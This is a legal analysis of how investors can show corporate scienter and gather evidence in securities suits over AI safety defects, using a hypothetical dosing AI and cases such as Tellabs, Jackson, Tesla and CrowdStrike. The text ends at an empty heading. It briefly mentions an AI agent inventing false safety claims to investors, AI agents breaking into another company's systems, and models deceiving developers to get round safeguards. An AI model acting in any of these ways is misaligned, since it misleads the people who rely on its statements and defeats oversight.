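Suppose an engineer at Dosewell's developer has read the hospital's letter about the injured child but says nothing to investors. A spokesman who has never heard of the letter tells them, and believes, that no missed warning has ever harmed a patient. To recover damages from the company, the investors must show corporate scienter, meaning the company itself had a guilty state of mind.

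If a court could combine the engineer's knowledge with the spokesman's words, the company would have committed a fraud that nobody in it intended. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way. It looks at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. The court reasoned that common-law fraud requires a person who made or caused the false statement to have actually had the fraudulent state of mind.

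Under this rule, the engineer's knowledge counts if she drafted the spokesman's answer knowing it was false, but not if she only read the letter. The court also refused to presume that senior officers wrote a company's unsigned statements, so investors need an officer's signature or particular facts about what the officer contributed.

### A falsehood too large to miss

When the Tellabs case returned to the Seventh Circuit, Posner adopted the Fifth Circuit's list and explained why. He imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings, which executives then repeat in good faith. The executives may have been careless, but nobody has committed fraud. The result is the same if an embezzler inflates the figures to hide his theft, because he is acting for himself, not the company. Posner left open the case of an employee who deceives her superiors to help the company, though he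 thought the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would make the company liable. A product manager who hides Dosewell's failures so that the launch can go ahead would be such an employee.

Posner also thought that investors do not always have to name the guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, whoever approved the announcement would have known enough about the company to see that it was false.

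The Second Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008). Dynex and a subsidiary had sold bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes, and the share of borrowers behind on their payments rose from 1.35 percent in August 1999 to 5.01 percent in November 2001. The investors alleged that the companies had lent recklessly and then misrepresented why the loans were failing. The trial judge dismissed the claims against two named officers but not those against the companies. Judge John Walker held that a complaint can, in principle, adequately allege a company's scienter without doing so for any named officer. At trial, investors must prove that some agent of the company acted with scienter, but their complaint only has to support a strong inference that one did.

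The investors still lost. They said executives had access to data on missed payments and repossessions that would have revealed the bad lending. Walker replied that they had not alleged that anyone compiled the data into a report showing this.

The Ninth Circuit also accepts that a statement may be "so important and so dramatically false" that some official must have known, according to the Sixth Circuit's survey of the case law in *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014). But in the case before it, the Ninth Circuit still required facts about the people who had made the statements. Few claims about AI safety would be false enough for this exception. It might cover a company that claimed "Nobody has ever got past our safeguards" while recording thousands of successful attempts a week. If a company claimed that its safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts and the true figure was 96 percent,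 the exception would not apply, because the people who approved the claim could easily have believed it.

### The Sixth Circuit's middle rule

The Sixth Circuit was partly correcting its own Firestone ruling, which contained language suggesting that a company knew whatever any employee knew at work. On that reading, a company might be liable because a junior employee in another country knew that a statement was wrong. But the court also saw a danger in the Fifth Circuit's approach. It quoted Craig Griffin's 1989 warning that a company could remain in "conscious ignorance" by keeping its departments from talking to one another.

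The court adopted most of a rule that Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal had proposed in 2006. A judge may consider the state of mind of:

- the person who made the statement;
- anyone who authorised, prepared, reviewed or approved it beforehand, or supplied information for it;
- any director or senior manager who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterwards.

The last group goes beyond the Fifth Circuit's list. If Dosewell's head of safety knew about the child, read the spokesman's assurance in a newspaper and did not correct it, her knowledge could count as the company's.

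Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its billing complied with the law. A vice-president had run internal audits that allegedly found false claims for government payment, and the court counted his knowledge as the company's. It did not count the knowledge of the chief operating officer, who had ordered one of the audits, because the complaint did not allege that he had seen the results or helped with the statements to investors.

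The investors lost anyway, because Stone's knowledge did not show that Omnicare meant to deceive anyone. They alleged that when Stone told the chief executive the results of one audit, the chief executive told him to look for another job. The complaint did not include those results, so the court called the investors' reasoning speculative, "however persuasive its logic". That seems harsh, since executives rarely push out an auditor for reporting good results, but without the number of pharmacies or claims involved, the judges could not tell whether the audit contradicted a general statement about the whole company.

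The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), an advocacy group, argues that the Sixth Circuit's rule conflicts with *Janus*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court held that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. The objection is weak where the company issued the statement itself, because *Janus* did not decide whose knowledge inside the company matters. It is stronger against counting the knowledge of managers who only tolerated a statement others made.

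### Surgical gowns that failed their tests

The Second Circuit's *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) concerned a safety defect that several employees knew about. Kimberly-Clark and a company it had owned, now called Avanos, sold the MicroCool surgical gown to hospital staff treating patients with infections such as Ebola. They said it met Level 4, the highest industry rating for keeping out fluids and microbes. Ronald Jackson, an Avanos shareholder, alleged that the gown had failed numerous quality tests and that the companies misled investors about its rating from August 2014 to April 2016.

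After the trial judge dismissed his complaint, Jackson tried to add testimony from a fraud trial that customers had brought in California. Joanne Bauer, who ran Kimberly-Clark's healthcare division and reported to the company's chief executive, Thomas Falk, had held a meeting about the failures. Bernard Vezeau, a marketing director, had prepared documents about the failures for senior executives and said Falk had seen the documents. A third employee, Keith Edgett, testified that Falk knew of the problems.

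The trial judge thought this was too speculative. The testimony did not establish exactly what Falk had heard, and Vezeau had clarified that he only assumed Falk had received the presentations. Jackson then dropped his claims against Falk and the other individuals, and appealed only against the companies.

Jackson therefore needed somebody else whose state of mind would count as the company's. The Second Circuit accepted that the three employees knew of the problems, but they had raised the alarm, which suggested that they were honest. The complaint also provided no "connective tissue" between the employees and the statements to investors, because it did not allege that they had written or reviewed any of those statements. Jackson's claim that other senior executives had received warnings failed because he did not identify those executives.

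The California jury had already found that the companies intentionally deceived their customers, but this did not settle the matter either, because different people might have been responsible for misleading investors. *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (2020), an article by lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the court's holdings "powerful tools for defendants".

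Employees who reported a defect are the most likely to have left a record of it, but after *Jackson* those records help investors mainly by showing whom the employees warned. Falk was the only recipient Jackson had named, and Jackson stopped relying on him. His argument about Bauer, the head of the division, might have been stronger if he could have alleged that she approved the companies' descriptions of the gown. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, he could have argued that it was enough for her to tolerate them.

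Investors in an AI developer may find this connection easier to make because developers often publish a system card, a report on how they tested a new model and what they found. The staff who ran the tests usually supply the results and may write parts of the text, whereas a chief executive's remark in an interview has no comparable set of contributors. If a tester knowingly left out a serious failure, her state of mind would count in both the Fifth and the Sixth Circuits.

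### What executives must know about their main product

Jackson also argued that the gown was a "key product", so senior managers must have known about its failures. This is the core-operations inference, which assumes that executives know the important facts about their company's main business. Posner relied on it for Tellabs's two switching systems. Jackson supported it only by calling the gown a key product, which the Second Circuit held was plainly not enough.

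In the Washington Mutual case, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to rely on an inference that management knew, without further details, only in rare cases where it would be "absurd" to think otherwise. In other cases, investors need facts about what the executives saw or how closely they followed the product. Tesla's investors tried to show this by describing Elon Musk as a "hands-on" chief executive.

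The prominence of the particular fact matters more than the importance of the product. Tellabs's executives could hardly have missed a collapse in orders for their main product. Dosewell's chief executive would surely know if hospitals had switched the software off for a week, but she might never hear that it misreads doses entered in micrograms. Many AI developers depend on one or two models, so nearly all their defects are in a core product. If the inference covered all those defects, investors would hardly need evidence of what an executive knew.

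### California's rule for punitive damages

For punitive damages, California attributes knowledge to a company by rank, counting only what its officers, directors and managing agents knew. In *White v. Ultramar Inc*, the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

In 2017, the jury awarded the gown customers about $4.2 million in compensation and $450 million in punitive damages against the two companies. In *Bahamas Surgery Center, LLC. v. Kimberly-Clark Corporation, et al* (Central District of California, 2018), Judge Dolly Gee reduced the punitive award, cutting Kimberly-Clark's share from $350 million to about $19.4 million. But she called the evidence of scienter "quite substantial". Vezeau had testified that fixing the gown was not a priority because it would have reduced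 profit margins, and Bauer did not dispute saying that she was "sick and tired of the noncompliance problems".

The Ninth Circuit overturned the judgment in July 2020 for a reason unrelated to what the companies knew. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bahamas Surgery Center v. Kimberly Clark Corp*, the surgery centre representing the customers could not sue on their behalf because it had suffered no injury traceable to Kimberly-Clark.

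A senior product manager who knowingly sold a dangerous version of Dosewell could expose the company to punitive damages in California, even if she had no part in any public statement. Her knowledge would not count in *Jackson* without a link to what the company told investors. The Sixth Circuit would consider the state of mind of an analyst who supplied a false safety figure, but he is too junior to be a managing agent. That requirement can defeat even a very large award. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a suit over dry-cleaning chemicals in which the city of Modesto won $75 million in punitive damages from Dow, but an appeals court agreed with Dow that the city had not met the managing-agent requirement.

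### Alerts that nobody has read

Suppose the developer runs a monitor that compares Dosewell's decisions with patients' later records. One night the monitor generates an alert that Dosewell missed a tenfold overdose and that a child was injured. The next morning, before anyone has opened the alert, the chief executive tells investors that no missed warning has ever harmed a patient.

All the courts' rules depend on what a person knew or recklessly ignored, so the unread alert is not yet anyone's knowledge. The closest precedent is Dynex's data on missed payments. The alert is better evidence because the software has already flagged the event and investors could quote its text and date. But investors would still have to connect the alert to somebody responsible for the statement.

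Plaintiffs could argue that not reading the alert was reckless. The Second Circuit allows an inference of scienter against defendants who "failed to check information they had a duty to monitor". That argument would be strong if the company's procedure required staff to review alerts before any public assurance about safety, and the chief executive had told them to skip the review. If the monitor had produced 10,000 alerts that month and all but ten were false alarms, the argument would be weak.

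A company may need to check an alert even after someone has read it. *Tellabs and Pleading a Strong Inference of Scienter* (Gorman, 2009) describes a suit over fictitious sales at the Brazilian subsidiary of Baxter, a healthcare company. The Seventh Circuit held that managers may not lie but are "entitled to investigate for a reasonable time" before disclosing a problem. Dosewell's chief executive could therefore stay silent while engineers checked the alert, but she could not repeat her assurance as though the alert had never arrived.

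### Statements by an AI agent

A company may also let an AI agent answer investors' questions. If the agent writes that Dosewell has never missed a dangerous dose, the company will struggle to disown the statement. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Investors alleging fraud would still have to identify a person who had scienter.

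That person could be a manager who instructed the agent to deny known defects, or an executive who knew that the agent invented safety claims and left it running. If the agent produced the falsehood unprompted and nobody had reason to expect it, the company was careless at most.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake, the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote that side's software. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less useful for an AI agent, whose programmers do not choose its answers and may never see them.

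The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that companies could escape liability by handing work to software. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he proposes that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide. He borrows the idea from philosophers who argue that a notebook can be part of the memory of a forgetful man who relies on it. On this reasoning, a monitor that managers consult every day is more likely to count as part of the company's mind than a log nobody uses. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes treating software as an employee if the company substantially controls it and benefits from it.

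The employee model would hardly help investors who rely on the unread alert. A monitor that detected the injury but contributed nothing to the chief executive's statement would be in the same position as the employees in *Jackson*. The model could matter a great deal if one AI agent had processed the incident file and then written the false answer to investors, because the same "employee" would have had the knowledge and made the statement. A court would still have to decide whether software can intend to deceive, or whether the law should treat it as if it did.

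American appeals courts do not appear to have ruled on a case about an AI developer's knowledge of a safety defect. Abril and Olazábal's proposal would have let judges consider the state of mind of "the corporation itself" as well as that of the people in it. When the Sixth Circuit drew on the proposal in 2014, it left that part out, calling it "highly theoretical".

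## How can a plaintiff get the evidence before discovery?

If reporters, Congress or an earlier lawsuit have not already revealed a developer's internal records, investors have to find people who saw them, study what the developer has published, or use a legal right to inspect its files.

### Unnamed employees

Investors' lawyers usually begin by having an investigator interview former employees, whom the complaint calls "Confidential Witness 1" and so on. Dosewell's former safety manager would be a useful witness because, even without a copy of the hospital's letter, she can say who wrote it, who received it and when.

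A few weeks after *Tellabs*, Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit gave anonymous witnesses little credit in *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc*. The complaint, over fictitious sales at Baxter's Brazilian subsidiary, relied on five of them. Easterbrook (2007) wrote that they might have axes to grind, might be lying or might not exist. He thought a judge could not weigh guilty and innocent explanations without knowing who was talking, so judges must discount what anonymous witnesses say, and "usually that discount will be steep". He added that anonymity doesn't protect witnesses from retaliation, because defendants can demand their names in discovery.

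Easterbrook said that an anonymous source might still corroborate a named one, so a commentator on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2007) went too far in accusing the court of using *Tellabs* to eliminate confidential witnesses. But Easterbrook's reasoning has weaknesses. Judges are supposed to assume that the alleged facts are true, and the Supreme Court had noticed the anonymous sources in *Tellabs* without objecting to them (Mondaq, 2007). Anonymity also does protect a witness if the judge dismisses the case before discovery, when the names would come out. Six months later the same court let the Tellabs investors proceed on the word of anonymous sources whose jobs and corroborating accounts made them believable.

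The Baxter case also depended on a date. One source said he had told the chief financial officer about the fraud in the first half of May 2004, and Baxter filed the disputed quarterly report on 10 May. Even if the source was truthful, the conversation might have come after the filing. An AI safety researcher who remembers only that she warned her boss "in the spring" would leave investors with the same uncertainty about timing.

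In the western states, judges follow the Ninth Circuit's *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp* (2009). A complaint must describe each witness in enough detail to show that the witness is reliable and knows the facts personally, and the witness's account must indicate scienter. Judges consider how detailed the accounts are, whether they make sense and whether other facts support them. If documents or other facts give good reason to think the company's statements were false, the investors need not name their sources.

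Digimarc's investors lost a suit alleging that the company had treated ordinary software costs as assets to inflate its profits. They described six witnesses' jobs well enough, but two of the witnesses had left before the relevant period, and one of those two had worked in human resources and had never seen the finance department's work firsthand. Another witness repeated what a financial analyst had told her about a division president's instructions to other staff. The court did not automatically exclude hearsay, but it found this account too vague because it did not identify the projects or the employees.

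Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit rejects securities claims, viewing confidential witness allegations with skepticism* reports that the Ninth Circuit has since applied the same test in a suit against J2. Under that test, an engineer who ran Dosewell's dose tests could describe the results, but she would be a poor witness to what the chief executive knew unless she had sent the chief executive the results or attended a meeting with her. An executive assistant might be a much better witness to what the chief executive knew.

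### The Boeing engineer who denied everything

This method failed badly in a case over an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. The new plane's wings failed a stress test on 21 April 2009. On 3 May, Boeing announced that the initial results were positive. The wings failed again later that month, but executives kept saying that the plane would fly in June, until Boeing cancelled the flight on 23 June. Boeing's shares fell by more than 10 percent in two days.

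The investors first alleged that "internal e-mails" proved the executives had known the flight would be late. The trial judge gave the emails no weight because the complaint did not say who had seen them, and she dismissed the complaint. The investors then described a source, a senior Boeing engineer who had worked on the tests and had access to messages warning the chief executive. That was enough for the judge to let the case continue.

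Nobody had shown the complaint to the engineer, Bishnujee Singh. He had worked for a contractor, not for Boeing, and he testified that he worked on a different model and never had access to the messages. The ABA Journal's *Robbins Geller's Suit Is Tossed After Its Insider Source Disavows Claims* reports that he went unannounced to the offices of Boeing's lawyers and told one of them that the investors' investigators had demanded he admit to seeing documents he had never seen.

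The judge dismissed the case for good, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. The investors suggested that Singh had changed his story to stay on good terms with Boeing. Posner (2013), in *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company*, answered that this did not explain why Singh would have spoken against Boeing in the first place. One possible explanation is that people may say more in a private interview than in front of the company's lawyers. But the investors no longer planned to rely on Singh at trial, and without him they had no way to show that the emails existed.

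Posner criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers more harshly. None of them had spoken to Singh before filing, and their investigator had doubts because the managers Singh named did not match what she could learn about Boeing's chain of command. Posner sent the case back for the trial court to consider penalties. In 2014 that court found that the plaintiffs' firm had broken the rule requiring lawyers to investigate before they file, according to Perkins Coie (2014), which represented Boeing.

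A lawyer can prevent much of this by reading the draft complaint to the witness and asking her to confirm it in writing. The lawyer should also ask how the witness knows each fact. Singh's supervisor swore that only people who needed the 787 test results for their work could see them, and many AI developers restrict their most sensitive test results in a similar way.

### Employees who speak publicly

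A named witness avoids Easterbrook's objection, and several former employees of AI developers have come forward in 2026.

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to xAI's leaders on safety.

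If Kim is right, Ba heard his warnings. But the account partly protects Musk, who might have assumed that his staff were following his instructions, and the leaders never heard the presentation. Much of Kim's account is also prediction, such as his claim that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. Any test results he saw would be more useful to SpaceX's shareholders. According to Kim's complaint, as quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the chatbot compared itself to Hitler. That work presumably left dated records. But Kim had been gone for nine months when SpaceX listed, so he could not say first-hand what its executives knew by then.

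On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

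The three sent a dated letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, so those groups cannot later say that nobody raised the matter. But the letter mainly concerns the dismissals, their effect on open disagreement, and OpenAI's commitments on monitoring. To support a fraud claim, one of the researchers would have to describe something like a report about the break-in that reached an executive before she made a statement inconsistent with it.

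Some warnings are even weaker evidence of fraud. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council. His view may be well informed, but Anthropic gave investors similar warnings in its offering document.

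### What developers publish about themselves

A system card or an account of an incident is useful evidence because the developer can hardly deny writing it. Suppose the developer of Dosewell publishes a system card on 2 April stating that the software missed 100 of 4,000 dangerous orders. On 10 May its chief executive tells investors, "Our tests show that Dosewell catches every dangerous dose." The card proves that the company had the figure. If she approved the card, that is strong evidence that she had it too.

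But investors also had the figure. Easterbrook wrote in the Baxter case that companies need not disclose information that is already public, and Dosewell's developer would argue that its share price already reflected the misses. The investors could reply that few shareholders read a system card, and that one line in a long technical document did not cancel out the chief executive's plain assurance. Judges often leave that dispute for later in the case, but the public figure still makes concealment harder to allege.

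The publications are more useful when they contradict each other. Suppose the card says that testers found no way past the dose check. In August the developer publishes an account of an overdose, with a timeline showing that an engineer found the microgram fault on 12 March. The investors now have the company's own evidence that somebody there knew of the fault three weeks before the card came out. They would still need to connect that engineer, or someone she told, to the card or to the chief executive's statement.

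In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. These documents could help investors if they show when staff first noticed the problem. Anyone who bought shares after July would struggle to argue that OpenAI had hidden the break-in itself.

Later repairs usually add little evidence that a defendant knew of a defect. Baxter strengthened its Brazilian subsidiary's financial controls after the fraud, but Judge Easterbrook would not infer from this that anyone had known the old controls were inadequate. He cited a rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove fault. A developer that writes "we have since added a second check" has therefore not admitted that it knew beforehand that it needed one.

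### Reports to governments

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

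SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law, so investors cannot get them by asking the state. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The law also defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither Dosewell's missed overdose nor the psychosis reports about Larkspur would ordinarily qualify.

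SB 53 may help investors more through what it makes developers publish. The largest developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If a developer publishes a procedure under which the chief executive reviews every assessment, investors have a particular fact suggesting that she saw a given one. They can also challenge the description as misleading if the company did not follow it.

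The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under a separate article, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, generally have up to 15 days to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, so it is much broader than California's. But officials must keep confidential business information secret, and the Act does not create a public register of incident reports.

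| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office or national authorities |
| Harm to one user's health | Usually outside the definition | Covered if serious and caused by the AI |
| Can investors read it? | No, only an anonymised annual summary | Not as of right |

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists, investors' lawyers or an outside evaluator such as METR, although other laws may protect some of those. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further and can protect a worker who goes public if the authorities fail to act on her report, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger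 to the public.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report need not receive it. Investors can't see these reports before discovery, but a former employee who submitted one could say when she submitted it, and the sharing requirement would give investors reason to believe that senior people received it.

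### The board's own records

Delaware law gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. They need some evidence of wrongdoing first, but far less than *Tellabs* requires. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

This right used to be broad. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing gave shareholders who used it more than 630,000 pages, including emails. In March 2025 Delaware limited the right mainly to a list of formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with a decision. A presentation that the board heard without making a decision may fall outside the list. To get other records, such as emails, a shareholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. The company can also restrict how the shareholder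 uses the records.

Minutes are dated and record who attended, so they can be excellent evidence of what directors heard. A subject's absence from the minutes is harder to use. After the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria, shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee food safety. The minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, which helped the shareholders' case. In a fraud suit, the same omission would favour the directors, because it suggests that nobody had told them about the problem.

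SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law generally excludes emails and text messages from inspection.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

The discovery stay applies only to securities suits, so another plaintiff may get the documents first. Kim could ask xAI for his messages to Ba, and the family of the child injured because of Dosewell could ask its developer for the hospital's letter. Judges usually let a company keep such documents confidential at first, but many become public when a party files them with a motion or shows them to a jury. For example, the shareholder in the surgical-gown case used testimony from the customers' trial. If an employee has agreed to arbitration, the documents may never become public.

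A federal court can also halt discovery in a private state-court suit if that discovery threatens the federal court's jurisdiction. This stops investors from filing a second suit just to obtain documents. Kim's suit seems an unlikely target because it is an ordinary employment dispute.

Investigators can obtain far more than shareholders can, but they choose what to publish and when. Congress released Boeing's internal messages while it was still investigating. A state attorney general normally keeps a company's files confidential until she sues, and then quotes only what she needs for her own case.

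### When a judge will lift the stay

The stay of discovery has two exceptions, one for preserving evidence and one for preventing undue prejudice. Under either, investors must request specific material, and needing it to improve their complaint isn't enough. The Ninth Circuit held in *SG Cowen Securities Corp. v. U.S. District Court* (1999) that allowing discovery for that purpose would defeat the point of the stay.

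Plaintiffs have had more success with documents the company has already given to someone else. In 2002 Judge Denise Cote let WorldCom's investors see material the company had given to government investigators. WorldCom was bankrupt and settlement talks were approaching, so the investors risked negotiating without documents that others had. Copying the documents again would also cost little. Other judges have refused similar requests where the investors faced no comparable disadvantage. A fund suing OpenAI might make Cote's argument about files the company produces in response to California's subpoenas, but showing that the state has the files would not be enough.

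The preservation exception is narrower. The company already has to keep relevant documents, so investors need a real reason to fear that some will disappear. Outside contractors may not know about the lawsuit, and judges have sometimes let investors send them subpoenas that only require keeping records. An investor might seek one for a firm that graded Dosewell's test answers and routinely deletes its files after 90 days.

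### Which sources lead to a document

| Source | Can it identify a dated record and who received it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee, named or not | Yes, if she wrote, sent or saw the record | Judges distrust vague or second-hand accounts |
| Public warning about AI risk | Rarely, because it is mostly opinion | It may say no more than the company has said |
| System card or incident account | It has a date but seldom says which executives read it | Investors could read it too |
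| SB 53 or EU incident report | Yes | The authorities keep it confidential |
| Board minutes | Yes | They may omit the defect, and the company can restrict their use |
| Exhibits from another case | Yes | Investors do not control what becomes public |
| Documents released from the stay | Yes | Judges seldom lift it |

People outside the company may also have copies. The Dosewell investors could ask the hospital or the family for a copy of the letter the hospital sent about the child, without waiting for a court. The copy would prove the letter's date and contents, and the former safety manager could say that she gave the letter to the chief executive.

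## How have courts ruled on automated driving and security software?

The decided cases closest to a securities claim over AI safety concern Tesla's self-driving technology, a CrowdStrike security update that crashed millions of computers, and robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Tesla and CrowdStrike won dismissal. The suit against Cruise and its former executives is ongoing.

### Tesla's self-driving technology

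Two Oakland County employee funds alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk misled investors from 2019 to 2023 about how safe Tesla's automated driving technology was, what it could do and when it would drive without human help. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) that the funds had not adequately alleged either a false statement or scienter.

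The funds understood Musk to say that the software drove more safely than people do, but the judges thought he was comparing drivers who have the software with drivers who don't, because Tesla had told customers that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". On that reading, the funds' evidence about flaws in the software and how often drivers had to intervene proved little, because Musk was already counting on the driver to catch the software's mistakes. Crash rates for similar drivers with and without the software would have been more useful.

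Musk had also called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not treat this as a claim of full autonomy, because he had said he still had to intervene. That seems fair, since a car can finish some trips without help and need it on others.

Eight more statements concerned when full autonomy would arrive. At least four were clearly opinions, and the funds had not alleged facts showing that Musk didn't believe them. The funds relied on letters that Tesla sent to California's motor-vehicle regulator in late 2020 and March 2021, but these came after the statements they wanted to disprove. Tesla had also told the regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that the schedule was impossible. Extrapolating may be a poor way to forecast, but it isn't dishonest if he believed the result.

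The evidence of scienter had similar gaps. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the funds did not identify anything he learned from it that contradicted his statements. The letters to the regulator covered only the feature for driving on city streets. Two former employees described problems they had seen first-hand, but the funds could only speculate about what Musk knew and when. Musk had sold a large part of his available shares, but he needed cash to buy Twitter. He also sold only after the announcements that allegedly revealed the truth, whereas someone hiding bad news would want to sell before it came out.

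Customers who sue Tesla for false advertising do not have to plead a strong inference of scienter. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the Ninth Circuit still stopped a group of them from suing as a class, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

### CrowdStrike's untested updates

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against hackers. It runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine, and it receives frequent automatic updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and police departments. CrowdStrike's shares lost nearly a third of their value by the end of the month.

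Investors led by New York State's comptroller alleged that CrowdStrike had not tried these updates on a test system before release, had sent them to every customer at once instead of in stages, and had no quality-assurance team for them. According to their complaint, a CrowdStrike executive later admitted the first two failings to Congress, and the company acknowledged in its own review that proper testing would have caught the fault. This was good evidence that the testing was poor, but the investors still had to show that the company had lied about it.

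In *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (W.D. Tex. 2026), Judge Robert Pitman rejected the investors' challenges to 13 of 15 statements. The investors had taken several of these statements out of context. When the chief executive, George Kurtz, said "We test more than anyone else", he was discussing outside tests of how well Falcon stopped break-ins. A reference to a "quality assurance team" came from a passage about making products accessible to people with poor eyesight, and Pitman called the investors' use of it "borderline sanctionable". The company's claim that it always released new services in stages came from an engineer's blog post about data formats.

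The other two statements said that CrowdStrike met the requirements of the Defense Department and of FedRAMP, a federal programme that sets security standards for outside suppliers. The investors alleged that the company had broken four standards. Three did not apply at CrowdStrike's level of authorisation, but Pitman thought an investor might plausibly read the company's boast about "stringent requirements" as a claim to meet the higher level, though he called this a close call. The fourth standard required companies to separate certain duties, and gave quality assurance as an example. It was unclear whether this required a separate quality-assurance team, and Pitman declined to decide.

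His doubt about the fourth standard helped the investors on falsity but hurt them on scienter. If the standard could reasonably be read either way, Kurtz and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, might honestly have believed that CrowdStrike complied. The investors also had no specific facts showing that either man signed the compliance certificates, only a former employee's statement that Kurtz or another top executive had to sign them.

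The rest of the evidence was no more specific. Another former employee sent Kurtz and Sentonas a video message in March 2024 warning that understaffing was leaving critical problems unaddressed, but he did not allege that the message mentioned update testing. CrowdStrike released faulty updates that April and May, but the investors alleged no facts showing that either man knew about them. Both men were chief technology officers at McAfee in 2010, when one of its updates crashed customers' computers. That is decent evidence that they understood the danger of an untested update, but it doesn't show that they knew CrowdStrike was breaking a federal standard.

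The investors did not allege that either man had sold shares, and in the Fifth Circuit a complaint without a plausible motive needs stronger evidence of other kinds. Pitman found an innocent explanation more likely. Customers valued Falcon's rapid updates because they were automatic, so the executives may have thought ordinary testing standards did not apply to the updates. That belief would explain why CrowdStrike skipped the tests, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company advertised its compliance with federal rules. However, the investors had not identified who wrote the advertisement or what that person knew.

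Pitman gave the investors until 26 January 2026 to propose an amended complaint. That day their lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, filed the *Lead Plaintiff's Notice of Intention Not to Amend Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026), nobody appealed in time, and in April other shareholders dropped a related suit against the company's leaders.

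### How risk warnings affect the inference

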